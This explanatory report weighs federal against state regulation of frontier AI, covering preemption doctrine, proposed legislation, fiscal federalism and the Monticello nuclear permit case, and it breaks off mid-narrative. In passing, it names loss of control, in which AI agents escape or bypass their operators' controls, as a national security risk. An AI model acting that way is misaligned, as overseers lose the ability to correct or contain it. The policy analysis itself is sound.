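# Does National Security Justify Federal Control of Frontier AI? Federal Expertise and Its Limits

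## What federal control of frontier AI would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the United States, both the federal government and the states have begun to govern them, and since 2025 lawmakers, companies and scholars have argued over which should do so, or which should act first. California enacted a statute on frontier models in September 2025. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the dispute, and the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary tests. In this debate, people use "federal control" to mean things as different as a laboratory test and an order to switch a model off.

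### Frontier models and their risks

The most advanced models change over time, so a law that applies to frontier models needs a fixed threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the statute covers models that produce general output, adapt to a wide range of tasks and are trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months.

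A developer can easily count computing operations, but the count is only a proxy for what the model can do. *California SB 53* (2025) concedes in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

The federal executive branch instead defines frontier models by capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on each model, and there is no public definition, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out. A company can work out for itself whether it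 has crossed California's compute threshold, but under the federal order it has to wait for the government to tell it whether a model is covered.

People usually class four risks of frontier AI as national security risks. A model may help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon by supplying steps that would otherwise take years of training to work out. It may find and exploit flaws in software, an ability called "offensive cyber capability". Someone may steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, and could then run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. An AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, may escape its operators' restrictions, which is called loss of control.

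According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. It excludes lawful federal government activity and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

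The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the June order as continuing a shift from "AI safety", such as whether a model's behaviour fits human values, towards "AI security", such as protecting AI from cyberattack. Federal agencies still address loss of control, however. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, three agencies have issued voluntary guidance for cases in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing.

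In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got roughly 67 per cent right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even the questions they flagged as potentially dual-use. These are Scale's own figures, and they don't measure how much further a novice with a laboratory would get with such a model, which is harder to test.

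Scale built the test with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. The office was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This report calls it CAISI throughout. The newest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that the order did not change the statutory definition of AI. A federal document from late 2026 that refers to super intelligence may therefore mean ordinary AI.

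### How the Constitution divides power

Americans live under both a state government and the federal government, an arrangement usually called dual sovereignty (Nolan, Lewis and colleagues, 2018, *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power*).

States have a general power, called the police power, to make laws for public health, safety and welfare. They do not need a grant of this power from the federal Constitution. State rules on hospitals, insurance and building rest on it. The federal government has no such general power, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) notes. Congress must base each law on a power that the Constitution grants. Article I lets Congress regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states, declare war, and raise and support armies. Congress shares power over foreign affairs with the President, who negotiates treaties and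 commands the armed forces. States may not make treaties.

A frontier model falls on both sides of this division. Congress may regulate a company that trains a model in one state and sells access to it in the other forty-nine, because that is interstate commerce. Ohio may also protect the safety of the company's customers who live there. According to the law firm Bona Law, preemption disputes arise most often where Congress and the states share authority in this way. State law generally stands until federal law displaces it, but there are exceptions. For instance, courts will strike down a state law that discriminates against businesses from other states even if Congress has done nothing.

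### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land".

Federal law preempts state law expressly when a statute or regulation says that it does. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of a 1978 statute that barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services". Preemption is implied when courts infer it from the structure and purpose of a federal law. They may find that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, as the Supreme Court has held for locomotive equipment. They may also find a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. For example, a federal rule that required a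 warning label would conflict with a state rule that forbade it.

Courts decide these cases by looking at what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". The Court has applied this presumption unevenly, as the Congressional Research Service explains, and seems to make an exception for areas with a long and significant federal presence, such as maritime commerce. So it could matter whether a judge sees a state law on frontier models as a safety measure, a traditional state concern, or as an intrusion on defence.

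As Fu and Phillips-Robins read the Supreme Court, Congress may bar state laws in a field only if it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the private actors involved. The main attempts to override state AI laws in the year to November 2026 were policy documents rather than statutes: an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

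How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether it sets a floor, which lets states keep stricter rules, or a ceiling, which rules them out. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could demand the report within three days only if the law were a floor. Food labels have a ceiling of sorts, since Congress fixed the nutrition rules and let states enforce them but not change them. Car emissions are a hybrid, because Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but allowed California alone to seek a waiver.

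A single bill can change from blocking state rules to setting a federal minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on developers of models above 10^26 operations, would originally have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in three areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A rewrite that one of its sponsors outlined in November 2026 would let more protective state laws survive. Someone would still have to decide which laws count as more protective. A state might require faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, for example, and it is not obvious whether that would qualify.

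Laws also differ in whether they apply to development (training and testing a model before release) or deployment (offering the model or using it for a purpose). A requirement to test a new model for knowledge of nerve agents before release applies to development, while a rule on how a bank may use that model to judge mortgage applications applies to deployment.

The two sometimes overlap. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state has since replaced, put duties on developers because of the decisions that employers, landlords and others would make with the developers' systems. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them to the public. That counts as deployment under the definition here because the models are being used for a purpose, but the FRONTIER Act lists "internal use" separately.

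### Four things that "federal control" can mean

The mildest form of federal control is testing, in which a federal agency examines a model, before or after release, to learn what it can do. CAISI does this by agreement with developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Under Executive Order 14409, participating developers give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Testing could also be compulsory, but in either form it would not by itself change state law or give anyone the power to forbid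 a release.

A federal floor sets minimum requirements for every developer in the country and lets states require more. Congress could, for example, require each frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California already requires one from developers of the largest models, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains. A state could still add other requirements, such as an outside audit.

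Under exclusive federal regulation, the federal rules are the only rules on the subject. Air traffic has been regulated this way since 1958, when Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration to replace state law with "a uniform and exclusive system of federal [airspace] regulation". The subject can be narrow. Congress might regulate the development of frontier models exclusively and leave deployment, fraud and the protection of children to the states. Exclusive rules can also be weak or strict. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress replaced the state's law with a far weaker federal standard, whereas critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, complain that its rules are too heavy.

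The last meaning is executive command over a particular model, in which an official orders one company to hold a model back, restrict who may use it or shut it down. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to issue an "emergency order" against a developer whose activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown once a system had caused certain catastrophic incidents. Unlike a regulation, which sets requirements for all developers in advance, a command applies to one company, perhaps with very little warning, and a good deal depends on the official who gives it.

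The government could adopt any one of these or several at once. The FRONTIER Act alone would set national duties, limit what states may add and create a power of command. Anyone arguing for "federal control" therefore has to say which arrangement they support.

### Four kinds of expertise

The word "expertise" is used just as loosely. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of broad preemption often cite the concentration of expertise in federal agencies. Fu and Phillips-Robins use the term for both the FDA's thousands of scientists and the government's knowledge of national security, and they credit the states with understanding local housing and insurance markets. Different people hold these kinds of knowledge, so this reference uses its own division of expertise into four kinds.

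Threat knowledge covers weapons and what adversaries can do and intend to do, and it is often classified. An analyst who has read the intelligence on a foreign weapons programme may know which missing step is holding it up, and therefore which answer from a model would do serious damage.

Evaluation skill is the ability to measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. It includes writing new questions, because models learn the answers to widely circulated tests. Scale withheld DualChem's data for that reason. Governments, developers and private testing firms can all have this skill, which does not require secret information.

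Sector knowledge is knowledge of a field in which people use AI, such as medicine, banking or road traffic. State and federal governments both have it. For example, state officials know their insurance markets, and the FDA knows medicines.

Administrative capacity is the staff, money, legal powers and experience a government needs to write and enforce rules. It is easy to overlook because it involves no special knowledge of AI, but an office with excellent evaluators may still lack the legal power to make a company hand over a model.

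## The arguments for federal, state and sector regulation

People who want federal control of frontier AI rarely set out their argument step by step, but most versions of it rest on four premises:

1. Some risks of frontier models fall on the whole nation, wherever the developer happens to be.
2. Judging those risks takes classified knowledge and technical staff who are in short supply.
3. A government can best gather that knowledge and those people in one place.
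4. Building such an institution takes years, so the work has to start now.

Advocates of federal control conclude that the federal government should govern frontier models. Their premises give good support to that conclusion but much weaker support to the claim that nobody else should govern these models, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### Why the work might belong in Washington

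Few people dispute that some of the risks are national. A virus made with a model's help would spread across state lines, and someone in Florida could use a model trained in California to attack a power company in Ohio. According to Keith, even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

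The claim about classified knowledge is more contested. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argues in *AI raises the stakes for national security* that preventing the most serious risks takes technical expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. He writes that states acting alone often have to rely on holding companies liable after the harm. OpenAI has an interest in this question because it is one of the companies that state rules would bind.

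Lehane is right about threat knowledge, much of which state officials can't see without a security clearance. His argument is weaker on technical expertise, because developers and private testing firms also have evaluation skills, and a state could hire some of that expertise. States can also act before harm occurs, as California does by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Lehane himself cites the California and New York laws as a good example of states aligning with a federal standard.

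Experts are scarce, so gathering them in one place has advantages. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal agencies will attract people who can evaluate AI development far more easily than states will, and that a field with complicated safety trade-offs needs a lasting scientific institution. But they warn that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. Their argument is mostly about what the federal government could build, since they wrote in September 2025 that it still had a long way to go to match the technical capacity of Britain's AI Security Institute.

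*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) makes the fullest case for building federal expertise early. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI may have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the country may need serious regulation. He argues that the federal government will almost certainly have to do the regulating, because it has far more capacity than any state and only it can realistically take on complex, high-stakes national security projects. Since nobody can build the necessary expertise in days or even months, he concludes that the government should start as soon as possible.

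The argument holds if the risk is large enough to justify the cost of preparing, even if a catastrophe is unlikely. The same reasoning supports training firefighters before there is a fire.

Bullock's best evidence concerns administrative capacity rather than secrets. Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers, but its law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because developers pay their own auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause them the least trouble, restrained by little except the risk of a later lawsuit. A federal agency with rulemaking powers could license auditors, revoke the licences of bad ones and set rules on conflicts of interest. California has a similar problem. Elon Musk's company xAI complied with the state's law by publishing a framework that Bullock considers a cursory and general description of its practices,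 and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

These examples show why a capable regulator would be useful, but they don't guarantee that the federal government would be one. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Bullock argues that the legal powers are still worth putting in place in case the politics change. That is reasonable, although it might be years before the powers do any good.

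States can also use the argument about lead times. If a competent office takes years to build, a state barred from regulating frontier models until 2029 will not have one in 2029. Bullock would presumably reply that a state office would never be nearly as competent as the federal one. Even so, the state office might be the only one working.

### From federal responsibility to exclusive control

Bullock makes the capacity argument but rejects broad preemption. He was writing about the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft whose two sponsors later introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it barred states from regulating AI development for three years. He would accept narrower preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced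 state rules on the same subjects.

The claim that only the federal government may act doesn't follow from its responsibility alone, because responsibility for a task doesn't normally exclude others from working on it. The federal government is responsible for protecting the country from terrorism, but city police forces also investigate plots. If California makes a developer publish its safety framework, CAISI can still test the developer's model, and federal analysts keep their knowledge of foreign weapons programmes.

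The missing premise must be that state laws either obstruct the federal work or do more harm than good even when federal rules exist. A state could obstruct that work by, for example, forcing a developer to publish what federal testers had found about a weapons risk. But that would justify displacing only that law, and ordinary conflict preemption might already do so.

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had dealt with earlier technologies and found three main reasons for preemption: to stop conflicting state laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep an outlier state from imposing its rules on everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially on national security. Expertise is a reason for federal action, but it doesn't by itself make state action harmful. The other two reasons could explain why state action would be harmful, but they are mainly about commerce,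 and people would raise them about AI even if it posed no threat to national security.

Fragmented regulation can be dangerous. Congress created the federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. But if two states ask an AI developer for different reports, the result is usually a larger legal bill. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, cites a harder case, in which online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it.

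The estimates of what fragmentation costs are large but not very helpful here, because they don't isolate the cost of state laws on frontier models. CCIA's chief economist calculated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, cites an estimate that Colorado's AI Act could mean 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030, but Colorado has since replaced the law.

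Most state AI laws don't address frontier AI. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws that dealt directly with AI, according to a New York University count cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images, and 17 passed laws on AI in political advertising. States have since passed a few frontier AI laws, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions of those in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Three such similar sets of rules are hardly a patchwork, though the states could still amend them differently.

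Fu and Phillips-Robins think uniform rules are more valuable for model development than for most uses of AI. Training a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and the developer sells much the same model everywhere. This also gives an outlier state more power, because training one model for Vermont and another for Texas would be expensive. A large state's rule on training may therefore become a national rule in practice.

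They set three conditions for displacing an outlier state law. The rule must be unusual, it must be a bad one, and it must have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. They think Vermont's labelling law for genetically modified food met all three. Experts broadly agreed that the food carried no extra risk, Connecticut and Maine had passed labelling laws that would take effect if enough other states joined, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. In September 2025, they found no AI law that met the conditions. Colorado's came closest, but other states had not followed it.

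The American Mind's *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* treats frontier models as part of the country's security infrastructure in a race with China. It concedes that California's law is tamer than it might have been, but objects to the principle that one state could control the nation's security. A badly drafted California law could slow every large American developer at once, but so could a badly drafted federal law, which would be harder to escape. Competition with China is a reason to avoid slow or clumsy rules, whether state or federal.

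### What economic theory suggests

Fiscal federalism is an economic theory of how to divide powers between levels of government. It began with taxes and public spending, but it applies to regulation too. As Fu and Phillips-Robins summarise one prominent version, each issue should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its decisions.

The economist Wallace Oates developed much of the theory. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) uses pollution to distinguish three cases. Qᵢ is environmental quality in place i, and eᵢ is the emissions there.

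In the local case, each place's environmental quality depends only on its own emissions, Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Drinking water and household rubbish come close to this. Each local government can weigh the costs and benefits for its own residents, and because places differ, their standards should differ too. A single national standard would be too strict for some places and too lax for others. Oates's "decentralization theorem" formalizes this point.

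In the national case, Qᵢ = f(E), where E is the country's total emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. No local government controls the result, so the central government should set the standard.

In the spillover case, Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, ..., eₙ), so each place's environment depends on the pattern of emissions everywhere, as with acid rain. Oates thinks this case is complicated and the most common. Local governments will usually allow too much pollution because some of the damage lands on their neighbours, but a uniform national standard is generally not the best solution either.

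Frontier AI has examples of all three. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the developer's home state makes little difference. When a landlord in Denver uses software to choose tenants, nearly all the effects are in Denver. A chatbot built in California that harms a child in Ohio falls somewhere between. The theory therefore doesn't assign all of AI to one level of government. It supports federal rules most strongly for the risks that people usually class as national security risks.

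States can adopt rules that cost the country more than they save and reject rules that would save more than they cost, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state with no AI companies considers a strict rule on training that would prevent $10 billion of harm across the country but cost people elsewhere $12 billion. A second state, which hosts the companies, considers a different rule that would prevent another $10 billion of harm at a cost of $4 billion. The host state would get 12 per cent of the benefit, in line with its share of the population, but bear three-quarters of the cost.

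| | State without AI companies | State that hosts the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented nationally | $10bn | $10bn |
| Cost nationally | $12bn | $4bn |
| Net effect on the nation | −$2bn | +$6bn |
| State's share of the benefit | $0.2bn (2%) | $1.2bn (12%) |
| State's share of the cost | $0 | $3bn (75%) |
| Net effect on the state | +$0.2bn | −$1.8bn |
| State's decision | Adopts the rule | Rejects the rule |

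Each state decides sensibly for its own residents, but the country gets the bad rule without the good one. The host state would still reject the good rule if its share of the cost fell from three-quarters to anything above 30 per cent, or $1.2 billion.

Federal law can fix either mistake, but a floor fixes only one. If Congress adopts the good rule as a floor, the nation gains $6 billion from it but still loses $2 billion to the other state's rule, for a net gain of $4 billion. If Congress makes the good rule exclusive, the nation gains the full $6 billion. If Congress bars state rules and adopts none of its own, the nation gains nothing, which is still $2 billion better than leaving these two states alone. But the example assumes that the host state considers only its own interest. If it had been willing to pass the good rule, the same ban would have left the nation $4 billion worse off.

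Economists often recommend a subsidy instead of a command. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that the central government can pay a share of local spending that rises with the benefit to outsiders. Outsiders get 88 per cent of the benefit from the host state's rule, so the federal government would cover 88 per cent of the state's $3 billion cost. The state would then pay $360 million for a benefit of $1.2 billion, so it would adopt the rule. A subsidy works less well for regulation, because developers bear much of the cost and the state budget has no line for the federal government to match. It also doesn't stop a state from pushing its costs onto others.

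Agrawal and colleagues also describe a model in which local control is better when spillovers are weak and central control is better when they are strong. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007), however, shows that larger spillovers can make decentralisation look better when local governments choose to do more than the central government would, because more people benefit from the extra local effort. Something similar may be true of published safety frameworks. If California makes a developer publish one, Ohio residents can read it at no cost to their state.

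Host states might also weaken their rules to keep companies from leaving, which economists call a race to the bottom. Oates shows that competition between states can instead produce efficient rules if they are small relative to the national capital market, don't act strategically towards their neighbours and can use a full range of taxes. Competition tends to produce lax rules if states depend on taxing investment that can easily move. California's record so far fits the worked example fairly well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter frontier bill in 2024 and signed a light one in 2025, though he may have had reasons other than the state's share of the cost.

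### Experiment and insurance

In the worked example, Congress knew the right answer and was willing to act on it. The argument for state regulation starts from doubt that Congress would have either the knowledge or the will.

Nobody yet knows which rules make frontier models safer, so it may be useful for several states to try different ones. Justice Louis Brandeis made the general argument in his 1932 dissent from a Supreme Court decision against an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice. He wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country" (Center for the Study of Federalism, *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*). Fiefia uses the same image for state AI laws. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, gives the example of Utah, which lets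 companies innovate under observation with few rules, while California and Colorado have passed more comprehensive laws.

State experiments have helped Congress before. State and local governments tried emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, before Congress used it against acid rain in 1990. The early schemes showed that trading could work and exposed some design flaws. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates doubts that the national programme would have happened without them.

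Brandeis's condition is harder to meet for frontier AI. Castro argues in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* that a state isn't experimenting on itself when it dictates how developers build a model they sell across the country. His analogy is that states make cyclists wear helmets but don't regulate the design of bicycles. This is a good argument against state rules on how developers train their models. It is weaker against rules that require developers to publish a document or report an accident, because the rest of the country bears little of the risk if such a rule turns out to be useless.

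Another, less familiar objection is that states may not experiment enough. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, points out that a state bears the burden of its own experiment while every other state can copy the result. Ten states adopted California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. If copying is that easy, each state has a reason to wait for another to go first.

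Strumpf builds a model with two regions and two periods. In each period, a region either keeps its existing policy, whose payoff is zero, or tries a new one, whose payoff is θ + ε. The new policy's lasting value in that region is θ, which nobody can observe directly, and ε is luck, which changes from one period to the next. Trying the policy in the first period gives both regions evidence about whether to use it in the second. A region acting alone ignores the value of that evidence to its neighbour. A central government takes that value into account, but has to impose the same policy on both regions.

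In the model, the central government experiments more when the policy's values in the two regions are strongly correlated. This could well apply to frontier models, since a safeguard that works in Texas should work in Maine. But Strumpf also finds that local governments may experiment more when there are several new policies to try, because each learns more from testing something different than from repeating its neighbour's test. There are many untested ideas for governing frontier AI. The model also assumes that a single policymaker decides whether the central government experiments, whereas Congress has to assemble a majority.

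One argument for state laws is that they are insurance against federal failure. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg notes that Congress has never passed a general privacy law for the internet and sees no reason to expect better on AI. He argues that even a more effective Congress would miss things that several independent regulators would catch. He wants federal minimum standards for national security and other risks that cross borders, with states free to go further.

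State regulation can provide some insurance against Congress failing to act. Suppose, for illustration, that Congress has a 40 per cent chance of passing a needed rule in time, and a large state has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing one that would protect most of the country. The chance that at least one of them passes a rule is 70 per cent if both may act, but 40 per cent if Congress bars the state from acting.

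But more legislatures also mean more chances of a bad rule. If each of the 50 states independently had a 2 per cent chance of passing a seriously harmful rule in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64 per cent. Defenders of the states can answer that Congress can correct such mistakes, as it did when it overrode Vermont's food labeling law less than a month after it took effect. That answer is weaker if they also argue that Congress is too slow to regulate AI itself. It also matters a good deal which mistake is easier to undo, because Congress can eventually repeal a bad rule, after some harm, but can't reverse an epidemic by passing a law.

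Castro thinks preemption would make Congress act. He argues that advocates of regulation have no reason to compromise in Washington as long as they can take their proposals to the friendliest state. Fu and Phillips-Robins's history suggests that companies often need pressure more than advocates do. Carmakers called for national emissions standards only after several states had begun to consider their own, and food manufacturers began lobbying for national labels when many states were considering labelling bills. Alvarez adds that technology companies have often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules. If that pattern holds for AI, a ban on state laws would remove the companies' main reason to accept a federal law.

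A ban with an expiry date only partly solves the problem. Fiefia objects even to a three-year ban, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and many candidates had promised to act on technology. Even so, Lau, Frame and colleagues thought the states might move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Local harm and sector knowledge

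People who would leave epidemics and cyberattacks to the federal government often still want states to deal with local harms. If a chatbot defrauds pensioners in Toledo, their state legislator and attorney general will hear about it, and voters can punish both for doing nothing, while a member of Congress will have many other things to attend to. Alvarez also points out that states run elections and courts and license professionals. For example, one Texas court requires lawyers to certify that they have not used AI to fabricate evidence or citations. A judge knows what a false citation can do to a case and can write such a rule without access to classified information.

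Critics reply that the same accountability leads state legislators to disregard people in other states. A legislator in the state without AI companies would win votes with the $12 billion rule, because the people who paid for it couldn't vote against her. Castro and the R Street Institute add that states can protect their residents with general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, which apply whether or not someone used AI. These laws address much of the local harm, but they often work only after it has happened, and a state may want to prevent it.

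Both sides tend to agree that states should keep some power over how people use AI, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves them general laws, rules for deployers and protections for minors. But some rules on use also affect development. Bullock gives the example of child safety laws for chatbots, since a company may have to change how it trains the model to comply with them.

The argument from sector knowledge favors regulators who know a particular use of AI. Some of them are federal and some are state, so it isn't really an argument for the states. An error rate that hardly matters when a model drafts emails could kill patients when it calculates doses. A laboratory test won't show whether nurses check the model's answers, but a regulator who knows hospitals is more likely to ask whether they do. Fu and Phillips-Robins accept this argument for housing and insurance.

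However, sector regulators oversee licensed organisations such as banks and hospitals, so they are unlikely to notice a person using a general chatbot to plan a chemical attack. They may also struggle with a fault in a model that many industries share. A bank examiner could discover that the model leaks customers' data without knowing that a hospital inspector had found the same fault a month earlier. The developer could fix it for everyone, but someone would have to tell the developer about it, and both regulators may lack the power to require a fix.

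## Nuclear power and chemical plants as earlier cases

Nuclear power is the strongest American precedent for exclusive federal control of a dangerous technology. Congress treated it as a matter of national defence from the start, and the courts later stopped a state from setting its own radiation limits for a reactor. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite nuclear power as a field in which Congress has long considered federal expertise essential. Congress also regulated chemical plants because terrorists might attack them, but it let states impose stricter rules.

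### A government monopoly opens to industry

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The act created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and required it to own all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that made it. Private companies could not use the technology commercially, and strict secrecy rules kept technical information from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls this a virtual government monopoly. States had no private reactors to regulate and little of the knowledge needed to regulate them.

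The monopoly still relied heavily on private companies. In 1952, the AEC employed about 6,700 people and its contractors about 135,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, and the University of California ran the two weapons laboratories. But the government owned the sites and decided who could see the results.

Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies in 1954. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian nuclear power, and this worried Congress more than running short of electricity. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. People now cite the race with China as a reason to keep AI policy in federal hands, but Congress responded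 to a similar race in 1954 by giving up part of the federal monopoly.

The new act let companies own reactors licensed by the AEC and gave them access to much more of the technical data. The AEC now had to build weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock conclude that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth.

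The states also wanted a role. In 1959, Congress amended the act so that a governor could sign an agreement with the AEC and take over the licensing of certain radioactive materials. The amendment divided the work by the size of the hazard. States could take over radioisotopes, which hospitals and factories used, and amounts of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction, while the AEC kept reactors. The congressional committee that wrote the amendment described the hazard from radioisotopes as "local and limited", and much like that from the X-ray machines and radium that states already regulated.

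States that sign are called Agreement States, and 39 had agreements in force by the end of 2019. The committee hoped the arrangement would encourage states to "increase their knowledge and capacities". But it never allowed the state and federal governments to both regulate the same material for radiation safety. A state that signed took over that regulation and had to use its best efforts to keep its rules compatible with the federal ones.

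Something similar might work for AI. Congress could let a state take over part of a federal programme once the state showed it had the staff to run it. Congress would then not have to choose between trusting all 50 states at once and trusting none.

### What Minnesota wanted

In June 1967, the AEC gave Northern States Power Company a permit to build a 545-megawatt reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi about 35 miles north-west of Minneapolis. The plant would release small amounts of radioactive gas and liquid in normal operation. Federal rules capped the dose to any member of the public at 500 millirem a year. A millirem is a unit of radiation's biological effect, and Americans received 100 to 125 a year from natural sources.

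The company also needed a waste permit from the new Minnesota Pollution Control Agency. Two University of Minnesota scientists told the agency that the federal limits offered too little protection, while the company and General Electric, which was building the plant, insisted that the plant would be safe. The agency could not settle the question itself, and after a long search it hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a professor of sanitary engineering in Georgia who had once worked for the US Public Health Service and had challenged the AEC over radioactivity in the Columbia River. The state did find expertise, but only far outside Minnesota and in someone who had learned part of his trade in the federal government.

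In his report of January 1969, Tsivoglou wrote that people in Minnesota and elsewhere tended to exaggerate the dangers of radiation compared with those of other pollutants. But he thought the plant could, without unreasonable expense, release much less radioactivity than the AEC allowed. His limits would have cut the permitted doses to about 2 or 3 per cent of the federal ones, according to Walker. That is roughly 10 to 15 millirem a year.

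The state's draft permit of March 1969 limited radioactive gas from the plant's chimney to 0.01 curie (a unit of radioactivity) per second, averaged over a year. Over any seven days the average could rise to 0.05, the level at which an alarm had to sound. The draft also set separate limits for more than a dozen radioactive substances in the water. It called for charcoal filters or something equally effective, and for inspections of the fuel rods before the reactor started. Its stated policy was to hold pollution to the lowest level technically feasible and economically reasonable. The Atomic Energy Commission (1969) replied that states had no authority to regulate nuclear plants or their discharges for radiological safety.

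Minnesota issued the permit anyway in May 1969, with the limits Tsivoglou had recommended, but the decision pleased almost nobody. Some residents wanted no radioactive releases, and the audience of about 200 at the meeting shouted angrily at the decision. The company expected to stay within 1 per cent of the federal limits in normal operation but feared that low water in the river could force it to shut down.

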